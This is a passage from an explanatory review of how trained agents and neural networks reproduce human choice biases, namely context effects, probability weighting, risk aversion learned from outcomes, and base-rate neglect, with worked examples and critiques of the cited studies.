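The order of the agent's actions helps explain why. On both random gambles and attraction sets, it usually spent its first three steps calculating the value of each gamble. On random gambles, it made its choice at the fourth step in 55% of cases and compared two prizes in only 19%. On attraction sets, it compared two prizes at the fourth step in 92% of cases, and most often then chose the gamble with the best odds. Presumably the agent could usually identify the best random gamble from its calculations, but could not clearly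 rank the target and competitor on sets where they are worth the same.

People seem to choose differently from Chen and colleagues' agent. In a 2014 eye-tracking study, Noguchi and Stewart found that people moved their gaze between options more often than they gathered all the evidence about one option. Several theories of human choice rely on comparisons alone. Chen and colleagues note this conflict. Their agent has the same preferences as people, but possibly arrives at them through a different process.

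Noisier calculations strengthened the attraction effect, while noisier comparisons weakened it. Higher costs also weakened it, because the agent gathered less information before choosing. Chen and colleagues had no human data that tested noise directly, but time pressure gives an indirect test. In a 2012 experiment, Pettibone let people look at the options for 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds, and both the attraction and compromise effects were smaller when people had less time. Howes and colleagues closely reproduced this pattern by assuming that time pressure makes comparisons less reliable.

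### How much the fit tells us

Chen and colleagues fitted the agent to the human results by retraining it with different noise, costs and probability weighting. They arrived at these two sets of values.

| Fitted to | Calculation noise $\sigma$ | Comparison error | $\alpha$ | Cost of a comparison | Cost of a calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trueblood's suspects | 4 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
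| Wedell's gambles | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The calculation noise differs eightfold between the two fits, although Chen and colleagues report using the same distribution of training gambles for both. The difference may arise because weighing evidence against suspects is harder than multiplying a prize by a probability. But nobody measured how noisy the participants' calculations were, so the difference could equally be an artefact of the fitting.

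Across the settings Chen and colleagues tried, the agent's effect sizes ranged from 0 to over 0.43. The average human attraction effect was 0.17 in Trueblood's experiment and 0.14 in Wedell's, and they conclude that the model is flexible enough to fit individual participants. That flexibility also makes the match in size weak evidence for the model, because the agent could have matched a human effect of 0.05 or 0.40 just as well. The directions of the effects are stronger evidence, because one setting had to give the right direction in three different tasks and another had to give no effect in the neutral set. Chen and colleagues rightly claim only that the human pattern lies within the range of behaviour the agent can produce.

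As a stricter test of their model, Howes and colleagues fitted it only to switches towards the competitor, which Wedell had counted as a control, and then used it to predict switches towards the target. It predicted them in the correct three of the four conditions, but overestimated how often people made them. So noise and comparison are enough to produce the effect, but it is still unclear whether people's own noise produces an effect of the size observed.

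### When the habit loses reward

In Wedell's experiment, the target and competitor were worth practically the same, so someone who followed the decoy and switched between them would win as much on average as someone who always picked the same one. Chen and colleagues' results show that comparing options helps during training, but the reversals they measured also came from sets where the choice between target and competitor made no difference to the expected reward.

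Those sets are also unusual in the agent's experience. Odds and prizes were independent in training, so a third of random triples had the attraction pattern, in which one gamble beats a second on both odds and prize, while the third neither beats nor loses to either of them on both. But the target and competitor were seldom worth the same amount, and the decoy was never placed near a gamble on purpose.

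The last difference matters most for whether the habit is a good one. The two-thirds argument assumes that the decoy is a random draw. If a shopkeeper instead adds a slightly worse copy of one of the two items, that item beats its copy no matter how good the item is, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer it. This table shows how often the earlier shopper, whose own estimate is right 60% of the time, ends up with the better of the two original items.

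| Where the decoy comes from | Always take the target | Follow own estimate | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw, like the other items | 67% | 60% | 67% |
| Copy of an item picked by coin toss | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Copy of the worse item | 0% | 60% | 100% |

In the first world, the habit of taking the target is the best policy. By the last section's measure, with the share of right choices as the reward, a shopper who keeps this habit loses 10 percentage points in the second world. The loss in the third is 100 points, because the best policy there is to take whichever item has no inferior copy. Any shopkeeper who knew about the habit could exploit a shopper who learned it in the first world.

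Decoys sometimes lead people to choose a gamble with a lower expected value. In *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2017) made one gamble better than the other and used each as the target equally often, which corresponds to the coin-toss row. In their first experiment, 47 people saw odds and prizes as grids of coloured squares. One pair was a 20% chance of 40 points and a 44% chance of 25, worth 8 and 11 points on average. The decoy swayed people when the expected values differed by 3 points, but had no reliable effect when they differed by 6 or 9.

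Three further experiments set the gap between the options as a percentage, with one option worth the same as the other, 20% more, twice as much or four times as much. With gambles written out as sentences, the effect fell steadily and disappeared at the largest gap. With grids, it shrank but was still detectable at the largest gap. When people judged which rectangle had the largest area, the effect was only about 5% at the two smallest gaps and absent at the two larger ones. Some of these results, including the effect at 3 points in the first experiment, depend on excluding participants who chose the decoy unusually often.

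The decline fits the noise account, because a big gap in value is easy to see even with poor estimates. The losses at small gaps also fit it, if people bring a habit that works elsewhere into the laboratory. But the experiments don't show where the habit came from. Participants in the first experiment received a flat £7 and no feedback, and those in the others received course credit, so they had little reason to drop a habit that was losing them points.

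### Learning which computations to run

In Chen and colleagues' agent, calculating and comparing are actions like any other. Other researchers have developed this idea as meta-reasoning, or deciding what to think about and for how long. They treat a thought as an action that leaves the world unchanged, uses resources and returns information. Choosing thoughts well is then an RL problem, which a meta-trained network can learn to solve.

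In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) trained such a network on a snack-choice task. In the human version, people choose among two or three snacks while a tracker records where they look. In the network's version, each look returns the snack's true value plus noise with a standard deviation of 7. The true values have a standard deviation of only 4.33, so by the formula used for the insects, a single look should move the estimate just 28% of the way to the reading. The network receives a penalty of 0.005 for looking again at the same snack and 0.12 for switching to another. Training lasted 12 million episodes.

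Like people, the network learned to look at snacks it had looked at less, and with three snacks it soon stopped looking at the worst one. Linear decoders could read the correct Bayesian estimates from the network's memory almost perfectly, much as Mikulik and colleagues found with coins and dice. On a harder task, planning a route through a branching tree of rewards, both people and the network explored the more promising branches first. But only people went back to check the previous point on a route more often than chance.

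This extends the approach well beyond twelve actions and three gambles, and the network has to learn both which result to get and how to use it. The match with people again involved some tuning, because the researchers set the randomness in the network's choices partly to resemble the noise in the human data. They also didn't test for context effects. Each look gives information about only one snack, and the network has no action for comparing two, so a third snack could hardly change its estimates of the other two except by drawing looks away from them. Adding a noisy comparison action with a small penalty would be a good test of the explanation, since the attraction effect should then appear without fitting to human reversals.

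### How robust the effects are in people

The human effects are less stable than the early experiments suggested. *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making* (Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth, 2021) reviews experiments in which seemingly trivial changes removed or reversed them. The layout of a table can change the effects even when its numbers stay the same. When each option has its own row, people show the attraction and compromise effects but a reversed similarity effect. When each option has its own column, the similarity effect returns, the attraction effect nearly disappears and the compromise effect reverses.

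Context effects also depend on how the information is presented. In one experiment, the attraction effect disappeared when people saw television pictures of varying haziness instead of a rating such as "picture quality 5.5/10". When people learn about gambles by watching their outcomes, the attraction effect weakens, vanishes or reverses, and the compromise effect reverses.

Some of these findings fit an agent for which each comparison takes effort. A layout that makes it easy to compare two prices and hard to compare two weights changes the effort each comparison takes, and a picture makes any comparison less reliable. Chen (2022), in *Understanding Human Choices as Computationally Rational Processes*, reports a model that predicts context effects when the format of the information encourages people to compare attributes. *Attentional Dynamics Explain the Elusive Nature of Context Effects*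 offers an explanation based on attention instead. The reversals are harder to explain by noise. As comparisons become noisier or take more effort, the agent's attraction effect shrinks towards zero, but the noise account doesn't explain why it would become negative. In the model of Howes and colleagues, it became negative only when odds and prizes were almost perfectly inversely related, and rearranging a table doesn't change how they are related in the world.

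Phantom decoys, which people can see but cannot choose, cause a similar problem. If a phantom beats the target, the same counting of orderings gives the target only a one-third probability of being better than the competitor, so people should avoid the target. They did so in a 2012 experiment with monetary gambles, but in a 2007 experiment with consumer products such as computers, the phantom made the target more popular in four of five conditions. In that study's second experiment, 79 of 262 participants consistently favoured the target, 27 consistently avoided it, and most of the rest showed little effect either way. Whether people know beforehand that the best option is unavailable also seems to matter, and Howes and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no straightforward way to represent this.

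According to Spektor and colleagues, people who show the attraction effect also tend to show the compromise effect, but not the similarity effect. Chen and colleagues' agent shows all three with one policy, and they count this as a success because the averages in Trueblood's data show all three. But those averages could have come from a mixture of people, some prone to the attraction and compromise effects and others to the similarity effect. To reproduce that mixture, a modeller would need a population of agents with different noise and costs, and would have to check whether the settings that strengthen the attraction effect also weaken the similarity effect.

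## Distorted probabilities and attitudes to risk

In the gamble-choosing agent, noise affected the calculation of a gamble's value. Noise can also enter earlier, when an agent perceives the probability of winning. An agent that handles this noise well will misjudge probabilities much as people do.

When people read a description of a gamble, they tend to choose as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's model of risky choice, replaces each probability $p$ with a weight

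$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

A $\gamma$ of 1 leaves probabilities unchanged. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate for gains was 0.61, which makes a 5% chance count as about 13% and a 95% chance as about 79%. The curve has an inverse S shape, steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in between.

People who learn about a gamble by trying it often do the reverse and choose as if rare outcomes were even rarer than they are. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev drew attention to this gap between description and experience in 2004. Small samples are part of the reason. If a gamble has a 5% chance of paying a prize, someone who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of never winning, and a person who goes by the observed frequency will then treat the prize as impossible.

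### Reading a probability through noise

The pattern for described gambles follows from a noisy reading combined with a learned prior. It is easiest to derive in log-odds, $\lambda = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are 0 at 50%, −2.94 at 5% and +2.94 at 95%. Suppose the agent's reading is $r = \lambda + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$. Suppose also that the log-odds in its training gambles followed a bell curve with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$. This is the insect problem again with a single measurement, so the best estimate is a weighted average of the reading and the training mean:

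$$\hat{\lambda} = k\,r + (1-k)\,m, \qquad k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

If the two variances are equal, each part gets half the weight. With a training mean of even odds, an accurate reading of 5% moves from −2.94 to −1.47, which is about 19%. A reading of 95% becomes 81%. (The 19% is a median. Given this reading, the true chance is equally likely to be above or below it. The mean is a little higher, at about 21% if both standard deviations are 1.)

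An agent that acts on these medians makes four kinds of error.

| Gamble | Sure alternative | True value of gamble | Agent's estimate | Agent takes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning 100 | win 10 | 5 | 19 | the gamble | 5 |
| 95% chance of winning 100 | win 85 | 95 | 81 | the sure win | 10 |
| 5% chance of losing 100 | lose 10 | −5 | −19 | the sure loss | 5 |
| 95% chance of losing 100 | lose 85 | −95 | −81 | the gamble | 10 |

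Psychologists call this combination the fourfold pattern of risky choice, and people show it too. The first row resembles buying a lottery ticket and the third resembles buying insurance.

These choices were good ones in the training world. Half of the training gambles with a reading of 5% had a true chance above 19%, so an agent that always took the sure 10 instead would have earned less. The same choices lead to losses when an experimenter repeatedly offers gambles whose true chance is exactly 5%.

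Training on mostly rare events removes this error. If the training log-odds centre on 5%, the agent reads 5% as 5% and takes the sure 10. Its readings still vary, so with both standard deviations at 1, it takes the bad gamble after about 7% of readings, compared with 93% for the agent trained around even odds. But it now makes errors elsewhere, as the third row of the next table shows.

| Centre of training probabilities | 5% read as | 50% read as | 95% read as |
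|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | 50% | 81% |
| 34% | 14% | 42% | 76% |
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 50% |
| Tversky and Kahneman's curve for people | 13% | 42% | 79% |

The agent trained on rare events would take a sure 60 over a 95% chance of 100, which lowers its expected payoff by 35. The second row comes close to the human curve, but its centre of 34% is just the point where the human curve leaves a probability unchanged.

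The equal weights are also an assumption. Because the model has two adjustable parameters, a good fit to one curve is weak evidence for it. A better test is to change the probabilities someone is used to and see whether the distortion changes.

Noise can also come from thinking of too few cases. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose that people judge a probability by recalling or imagining a few examples. If an event happens in $N_A$ of $N$ examples, the estimate is

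$$\hat{p} = \frac{N_A + \beta}{N + 2\beta}$$

where $\beta$ describes the prior. With $\beta = 1$, this is the counting rule that the coin network learned. Someone who imagines ten throws at a coconut, each with a true 5% chance of hitting, will give an average estimate of 12.5%. The raw frequency would be right on average but often far off, and Jacob Bernoulli calculated that it takes more than 25,000 samples to be practically certain of landing within two percentage points of the truth.

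The rule makes probability estimates more accurate but less consistent with one another. After one imagined throw that hits the coconut and knocks it down, it gives a probability of 2/3 for a hit, 2/3 for a hit that knocks the coconut down, and 1/3 for a hit that doesn't. The last two probabilities should add up to the first, but they add up to 1.

### Noise at the moment of choice

An agent that chooses between options using noisy estimates, without correcting for the noise, will tend to get less than it expects. Suppose two gambles are each worth 10, and the agent independently reads each one as 8 or 12 with equal chance. If it takes the gamble with the higher reading, that reading averages 11, even though neither reading is biased. Economists call this the winner's curse. *Perceiving Prospects Properly* (Steiner and Stewart, 2016) shows that the optimal way to perceive gambles under such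 noise overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones, because this corrects for the curse.

The noise may instead come after the agent has read every number correctly. Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal utility and probability functions for agents with finite computational precision*, put it in the final comparison, where the chance of choosing gamble 1 is

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U_1 - U_2)/\sigma}}$$

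Here $U$ is the internal value of a gamble, equal to a transformed prize times a transformed probability. They divided prizes and probabilities, both scaled from 0 to 1, into ten ranges each, and searched for the transformed values that would earn the most. Leaving the values unchanged was best when there was no noise, but with noise it was best to stretch out low numbers and squeeze high ones together, for both prizes and probabilities.

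An example with square roots shows why this helps. If two gambles are worth 0.09 and 0.04 and $\sigma = 0.1$, the difference of 0.05 gives the agent a 62% chance of choosing the better one. If the agent takes the square root of every prize and probability, the values become 0.3 and 0.2, so the difference doubles and the chance rises to 73%. Gambles worth 0.81 and 0.64 become harder to tell apart, but high-value gambles are less common, since about 60% of products of two random numbers between 0 and 1 are below 0.25. The argument holds only if the internal values have a ceiling, because otherwise the agent could multiply them all by a thousand and make the noise negligible.

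This transformation doesn't have the human shape, because it doesn't underweight large probabilities relative to small ones in a way that makes the curve steep again near 1. To get that shape, Juechems and colleagues had to add a penalty for uncertainty. They multiplied each gamble's expected value by $1 - H$, where the entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable the outcome is. A 50% chance of 100 then counts for about 15, and a 95% chance counts for 76. They argue that predictable outcomes make planning easier, which is plausible, but part of the human pattern still comes from a preference they wrote into the agent's objective.

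Two online experiments also tested people, with 100 participants in each and 167 kept in total. Participants made 250 choices between gambles. One group received the prize with the stated probability. The other always received the expected value of the gamble they chose, which removed any uncertainty they might want to avoid. As predicted, prospect theory's curve fitted the first group's choices better, and simple compression fitted the second group's better.

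This is hard to explain with the log-odds account, because both groups read the same kinds of numbers and noise in reading them should have distorted their choices equally. The human curve is also less fixed than textbooks suggest. In the second experiment, where one of the two options always had a stated probability of 100%, the first group's curve bent the opposite way.

### Putting precision where it is needed

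So far the amount of noise has been fixed. Efficient coding, an idea from neuroscience, holds that the brain reads values more precisely if it expects to meet them often. Frydman and Jin (2020), in *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice*, apply it to payoffs. In their model, a fixed number of noisy units each switch on with probability

$$\theta(x) = \sin^2\left(\frac{\pi}{2}F(x)\right)$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of expected payoffs below $x$. The number of units that switch on is the signal. Suppose there are ten units and payoffs range evenly from \$15 to \$25. Raising a payoff from \$20 to \$21 raises the average count from 5 to about 6.5. If payoffs range from \$5 to \$35, the same dollar raises it only to about 5.5, so the change is harder to notice.

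Frydman and Jin had people choose between a sure amount and a lottery, with payoffs from either a narrow or a wide range. In the thirty choices that were identical in both conditions, adding a dollar to the sure amount raised the probability of choosing it by 18.6% in the narrow condition and 13.7% in the wide one. People also answered faster in the narrow condition. In a second task, people only judged whether a number was above or below a reference number, and they were faster and more accurate with numbers they had seen often. Since that task involved no risk, the result supports the idea that experience affects how people perceive the numbers themselves. The estimated noise in the two tasks was correlated across people, though only at 0.30.

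A second experiment kept the payoff range the same and changed how often large payoffs appeared. Seeing large payoffs often should make people better at telling them apart, so that the upside of a lottery has more influence on their choices. People who had seen mostly large payoffs did take more risk on identical choices than people who had seen mostly small ones.

In *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting*, a working paper revised in April 2025, the same researchers (Frydman and Jin, 2023) asked people how much a chance of winning \$25 was worth to them. Some participants had become used to intermediate probabilities and others to extreme ones. In the intermediate range, an extra percentage point of probability raised the valuation by \$0.30 in the first group and \$0.18 in the second. An extra point adds \$0.25 to the expected winnings, so the first group overreacted and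 the second underreacted.

This result counts against the simplest version of the log-odds account, in which training changes the prior but not the noise. Under that version, an agent used to probabilities near 50% would pull every reading strongly towards 50% and should respond less to changes near 50%, but people responded more. Frydman and Jin's model predicts the stronger response because the prior affects both the precision of the reading and the estimate made from it.

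They also measured participants' priors directly, which earlier tests of efficient coding had not done. Both groups began with similar expectations, but after only fifteen trials these had diverged in line with the probabilities each group had seen. Within each group, people who more strongly expected probabilities in a given range were more sensitive to changes within that range. This is the closest human counterpart to changing an agent's training distribution, although fifteen trials in a laboratory may work differently from a lifetime of experience.

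Efficient coding can also explain the ordinary human curve if everyday probabilities are mostly extreme. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater estimated how often English phrases such as "doubtful" or "likely" express each probability, and fitted a Beta(0.27, 0.27) distribution, which is concentrated near 0 and 1. About 24% of its probabilities are below 5%, 30% below 10%, 42% below 30% and 44% below 35%. Someone who judges a probability by its rank among those they have met will therefore react more than twice as strongly to a rise from 5% to 10% as to a rise from 30% to 35%. Stewart, Chater and Brown proposed this kind of ranking process, called decision by sampling, in 2006.

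*Rationally Selected Utility* takes a similar approach to the value of money. It proposes that a nervous system with limited precision selects the utility function that either maximises average earnings or minimises errors in a given task. It reports that almost every utility function measured in experiments is close to optimal for one of these aims. This result should be treated with caution, because a theory with two possible aims and an adjustable level of precision can fit many results.

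### A network trained on arithmetic

In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) tested how the training distribution affects a small language model. They trained the model, which had about 10 million parameters, on a million equations such as 0.5 × 100 = 50, with no human choices or ordinary text. In one version of the training data, the probabilities followed the Beta(0.27, 0.27) distribution and the values followed a distribution fitted to debits from British bank accounts, where small sums are far more common than large ones. In another version, all numbers in the range were equally likely.

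They then froze the network and gave it the expected-value calculations for gambles that people had faced in earlier experiments. For each pair, they recorded the network's activations for the first gamble, the second gamble and the difference between them. They used these activations in a regression to predict how often people chose each gamble. The largest dataset had about 13,000 problems and 15,000 participants. The right-hand column below gives the results on problems held out from the regression.

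| Basis for the prediction | Variance explained | On held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on realistic numbers | 70.8% | 57.7% |
| Network trained on uniform numbers | 69.3% | 56.4% |
| Realistic numbers, scrambled answers | 61.4% | 38.5% |
| Untrained network | 21.0% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, from a text description | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Prospect theory | 51.5% | not reported |
| Expected value alone | 31.6% | not reported |
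| Network trained directly on human choices | 82.7% | 62.3% |

Training on correct arithmetic clearly helped, but using realistic numbers added only about one percentage point on this dataset. A further comparison of nine combinations of distributions found similarly small differences. The comparison with prospect theory is also uneven, because the regression can use hundreds of activations while prospect theory has only a few parameters.

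The network's internal representations give better evidence for the role of realistic numbers. Zhu and colleagues reduced the representation of each probability to a single number and plotted these numbers against the true probabilities. For the network trained on realistic numbers, the best-fitting $\gamma$ of the curve was 0.58, close to the human 0.61. Its representation of money was also more sensitive to losses than to gains, with a ratio of 1.4 compared with about 2.25 in people. The networks trained on uniform numbers or scrambled answers had less human-like curves. Zhu and colleagues did not fit these representations to human choices, so the distortion in them emerged from training.

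But the network doesn't make biased choices. Given new equations with realistic numbers, it assigned a probability of about 98% to the correct answer. If it picked the gamble with the higher answer, it would nearly always maximise expected value. Its internal distortion predicts human bias only through a regression on human data. The finding would be more relevant to agents if a network had the same training but too little capacity or time to finish the sum, chose gambles for reward, and showed the bias in its own choices. Zhu and colleagues trained a much smaller network, with 30,000 parameters, but its activations predicted human choices much less well.

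The main analysis excludes choices with feedback, so its results concern described gambles. Including those choices shrank the advantage of realistic numbers to 0.3 points.

### Distortions set by hand

Chen and colleagues' gamble-choosing agent also distorts probabilities, but it did not learn to do this in training. The distortion comes from the exponent $\alpha$, which they adjusted to fit the agent to human results. Their value for Wedell's gambles, 1.5, turns 5% into about 1% and 50% into 35%, so it shrinks small probabilities, whereas people choosing between described gambles inflate them. The agent is evidence about context effects but provides little evidence about where probability distortion comes from.

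In a thesis that uses deep RL to find policies adapted to particular distributions of risky choices, Chen argues that the fourfold pattern also emerges when an agent adapts to limits on its processing. This would directly demonstrate in a trained agent what the log-odds calculation derives mathematically. The decisive test is to compare agents with and without noise in their readings, when neither has any distortion built into its calculations. If the pattern appears only with the noise, it comes from adaptation.

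### Risk aversion from trial and error

An agent that learns from outcomes can become risk-averse even if it misreads no probabilities and its reward is risk-neutral. Suppose a left lever always pays 5 and a right lever pays 0 or 11 with equal chance, for an average of 5.5. An agent tries each lever once, then always pulls the one with the higher average so far. If its first pull of the right lever pays 0, which happens half the time, it stays with the left lever for good because it gets no further evidence about the right one. If that pull pays 11, the agent keeps pulling the right lever and can correct its overestimate, but a later run of zeros may still make it switch to the left one. In the long run, more than 80% of such agents abandon the better lever.

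Denrell and March called this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never again sit on one, hot or cold. The rule in the example is crude, and some exploration would reduce the effect, but Denrell showed in 2007 that even a risk-neutral learner following an optimal policy can come to prefer a sure option to an uncertain one with the same average.

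The training distribution can make the effect stronger. Suppose that every right lever in training either always returned 0 or always returned 11. One pull would show which kind it was, so the best policy would be to leave after a single 0. An agent trained this way would also leave the random lever as soon as it saw a 0, and would look strongly averse to risk although its training had included no risky levers.

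Niv, Joel, Meilijson and Ruppin found something similar in 2002 with simulated bumblebees. They used an evolutionary algorithm to select the rules by which each bee's small neural network learned from flowers, favouring the bees that collected the most nectar. The evolved bees adapted quickly when the flowers' rewards changed. They also preferred flowers with a constant amount of nectar to flowers with a variable amount but the same average, even when they had evolved without that variability.

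Fast learning explains the preference. A simple learner updates its estimate $V$ of a flower after each reward $r$ by

$$V \leftarrow V + \eta\,(r - V)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose one flower always gives 1 unit and another gives 3 units a third of the time and otherwise nothing. With $\eta = 1$, only the last visit counts, so the estimate for the variable flower is 0 after two visits in three, and the bee goes to the constant flower. With $\eta = 0.01$, the estimate stays near 1 and the preference nearly vanishes, but the bee takes far longer to notice when a flower has run dry. This works even if the bee learns equally from good and bad surprises, so it is separate from the effect of unequal learning rates.

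Learning from outcomes can also make an agent seek risk. If an option usually yields slightly more than the sure one but has a 5% chance of a disaster, most agents will see no disaster in their first ten tries and keep choosing it. This fits the human tendency to underweight rare events learned from experience. In the case of the levers, showing the agent what the other lever would have yielded on every turn is a simple way to check whether selective sampling is responsible. An agent that abandoned the right lever after an unlucky start would then see that lever's average recover and could go back to it.

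## Simple rules and neglected evidence from limited capacity

The insect agent went wrong because nobody told it that the new species came from a different group. But people often misuse a prior even when an experimenter has just stated it. A network can do the same if it is too small to combine every prior with every piece of evidence correctly. Training then makes it accurate on the questions that came up often but leaves it less accurate on the rest.

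Suppose an agent estimates the probability that a ball came from each of two urns, but has so little capacity that it registers only which urn the evidence favours, not how strongly. The correct probability for the favoured urn is 60% in half of its training questions and 90% in the other half. The agent has to give the same answer to all of them, and the best one is about 79%. This is the average of the two log-odds, converted back to a probability, and it minimises the average KL divergence of the agent's answer from the correct one. The agent therefore overreacts to weak evidence and underreacts to strong evidence. If nine in ten training questions have strong evidence, the best answer rises to 88%, which is almost right for those questions but 28 points too high for the rest.

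### Two opposite errors in people

In the 1960s, Ward Edwards and his students asked people to imagine 100 bags of poker chips, some mostly red and some mostly blue. The experimenters stated the proportions, said that someone had picked a bag at random, and described the chips drawn from it. People then divided 100 metal washers between two pegs to show how likely they thought each kind of bag was. They revised their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires, an error known as conservatism.

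*Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines* (Dasgupta, 2019) reviews early explanations of conservatism. One is that people think draws vary more than they do, but this doesn't explain why they are also conservative after a single chip, when the chance of red is just the proportion they have been told. Another is that people avoid extreme answers, but this doesn't explain why the amount of conservatism changes between experiments in which the right answer is the same.

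Kahneman and Tversky then found the opposite error, base-rate neglect. They described Jack, a 45-year-old who enjoys carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles, and asked how likely he was to be an engineer. One group heard that Jack came from a set of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other heard 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The first group's average answer was 55% and the second's was 50%. The odds should have differed by a factor of 5.4, so if 50% was right for the second group, the first should have said 84%.

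One equation can describe both errors. It gives the log-odds of an answer as a weighted sum,

$$\log\frac{Q(A)}{Q(B)} = \alpha_P \log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} + \alpha_L \log\frac{P(d\mid A)}{P(d\mid B)}$$

where $Q$ is the person's judgement, $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ are the priors and $d$ is the evidence. Bayes' rule sets both weights to 1. An $\alpha_P$ below 1 means base-rate neglect, and an $\alpha_L$ below 1 means conservatism. Suppose the prior for A is 90%, or nine to one, and the evidence is three to one against it.

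| Weight on prior | Weight on evidence | Answer for A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 39% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 87% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 58% |

In the second row, a different option looks more likely. The last row shows that someone can make both errors at once, as people do in many urn experiments.

### A network that learns to infer

Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *A theory of learning to infer*, argue that people don't work out each answer from scratch. Instead, the brain learns a mapping from questions to probabilities and reuses it, a method that computer scientists call amortised inference. Let $d$ now stand for everything in a question, including the stated prior. If $\phi$ are the weights of a network and $h$ is a hypothesis, such as which urn the ball came from, training looks for

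$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{d\sim p_{\text{query}}}\, \mathrm{KL}\left[\,Q_\phi(h\mid d)\,\|\,P(h\mid d)\,\right]$$

The average is over $p_{\text{query}}$, the mix of questions asked, which can differ from how often things happen. A child might often ask how squirrels breed, though few people ever see it. The mix hardly matters for a big enough network, because it can get every question right. A small network gets worse at one kind of question as it improves on another, so which kind it answers well depends on the mix.

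Training the network doesn't require the correct answers, only each hypothesis's prior multiplied by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis. Bayes' rule divides these products by their total, but the total doesn't depend on $\phi$, so training can leave it out. This saves the most computation when there are many hypotheses. The total is trivial to compute for two urns, but it has more than a million terms for a patient who may have any combination of 20 conditions.

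The network Dasgupta describes takes five inputs (one for the prior, two for the contents of the urns, and two for the strength and amount of evidence) and outputs one probability. The hidden layer between them can have as few as one unit, in which case everything the network uses from the inputs must pass through a single number. Unlike the recurrent networks of earlier sections, this one stores information about previous questions only in its weights.

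A slightly larger version, with two hidden units, reproduced the main findings of the economist Daniel Benjamin's review of urn experiments. Like people, it underreacted to evidence, especially when the sample was large or the urns were very different. It also underreacted to priors. Much as in the example with one answer for two strengths of evidence, this happened because the network gave nearly the same answer to all questions whose true log-odds were beyond about 5 (a probability of 99.3%), so its errors were largest on the most extreme questions. A version with eight hidden units gave almost exactly the right answers.

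Changing the mix of training questions also changed the small network's errors. When nine in ten training questions had evidence that favoured neither urn, its answers were almost always between 27% and 73%, however strong the evidence in the test. Answers in the middle had been right for most of its training questions.

### Controlling the errors by changing the questions

If capacity goes to whatever was informative in the past, an experimenter should be able to produce either error on demand. Dasgupta and colleagues tested this with 201 people recruited online. On each trial, participants saw a wheel of fortune and two urns, each containing ten balls. A spin of the wheel selected an urn, and participants used a ball drawn from it to judge which urn it was. The wheel showed the prior, and the colours in the urns determined the strength of the evidence.

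For the first 80 trials, one group had informative priors and weak evidence. The wheel favoured one urn with a probability of 70%, 80% or 90%, and the urns were split 5:5 or 6:4. The other group had weak priors and informative evidence, with the wheel at 50% or 60% and the urns split 7:3, 8:2 or 9:1. Both groups then did the same two test blocks of ten trials, one of each type. Dasgupta and colleagues also trained 40 networks on the questions that participants in each group had seen and gave them the same test. The last column of this table gives the answer to the earlier question calculated from the fitted weights. The correct answer is 75%.

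| Who answered | Informative in training | Weight on prior | Weight on evidence | Answer for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Prior | 0.88 | 0.70 | 76% |
| People | Evidence | 0.78 | 0.92 | 67% |
| Networks | Prior | 0.80 | 0.21 | 82% |
| Networks | Evidence | 0.29 | 0.71 | 46% |

People in both groups put more weight on the source that had been informative for them. Since the test was identical and every relevant number was on the screen, the difference must come from the earlier trials. This is good evidence that the mix of questions shapes the error. (The 76% is close to correct only because two errors nearly cancel.)

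But the effect was much smaller in people. Their weight on the prior changed by 0.10 between the groups, while the networks' changed by 0.51. One would expect this if people have more capacity than a single hidden unit, or if 80 trials have little influence compared with a lifetime of other judgements. The experiment also can't show whether limited capacity or a simpler habit caused the effect in people. Someone who has learned over 80 trials that the wheel is worth looking at may just keep looking at it, even if they could easily have used both sources.

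### Base rates that never change

Even a very informative source can get no weight if it was the same in every question. In a well-known problem, 85% of a city's taxis are blue and 15% are green. A witness who is right 80% of the time says that the taxi in an accident was green. The chance that it was green is 41%, but many people answer as if the base rate were irrelevant.

Most experiments on this problem gave each person only one base rate and compared groups given different ones. People took more account of base rates when Fischhoff and colleagues gave each person two. Dasgupta simulated both designs with base rates of 85% and 15%. A network trained on both adjusted its answers to the base rate, though still too little. A network trained on only one did not adjust its answers at all when the base rate changed in the test. Because the base rate was constant during training, this network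 could build it into its answers and save its capacity for inputs that varied. The total neglect depends on assuming that the network had never seen any other question, which Dasgupta acknowledges is extreme.

Unlike the insect agent, the taxi network receives the new base rate as an input, but it has learned to disregard it.

### Strength, sample size and surprising payoffs

If a coin lands on one side three times in five, and the question is which side, three heads in three spins and ten heads in seventeen are equally good evidence for heads, though only the first result is striking. In each case heads lead by three, so the odds that the coin favors heads are $1.5^3$, or 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77%.

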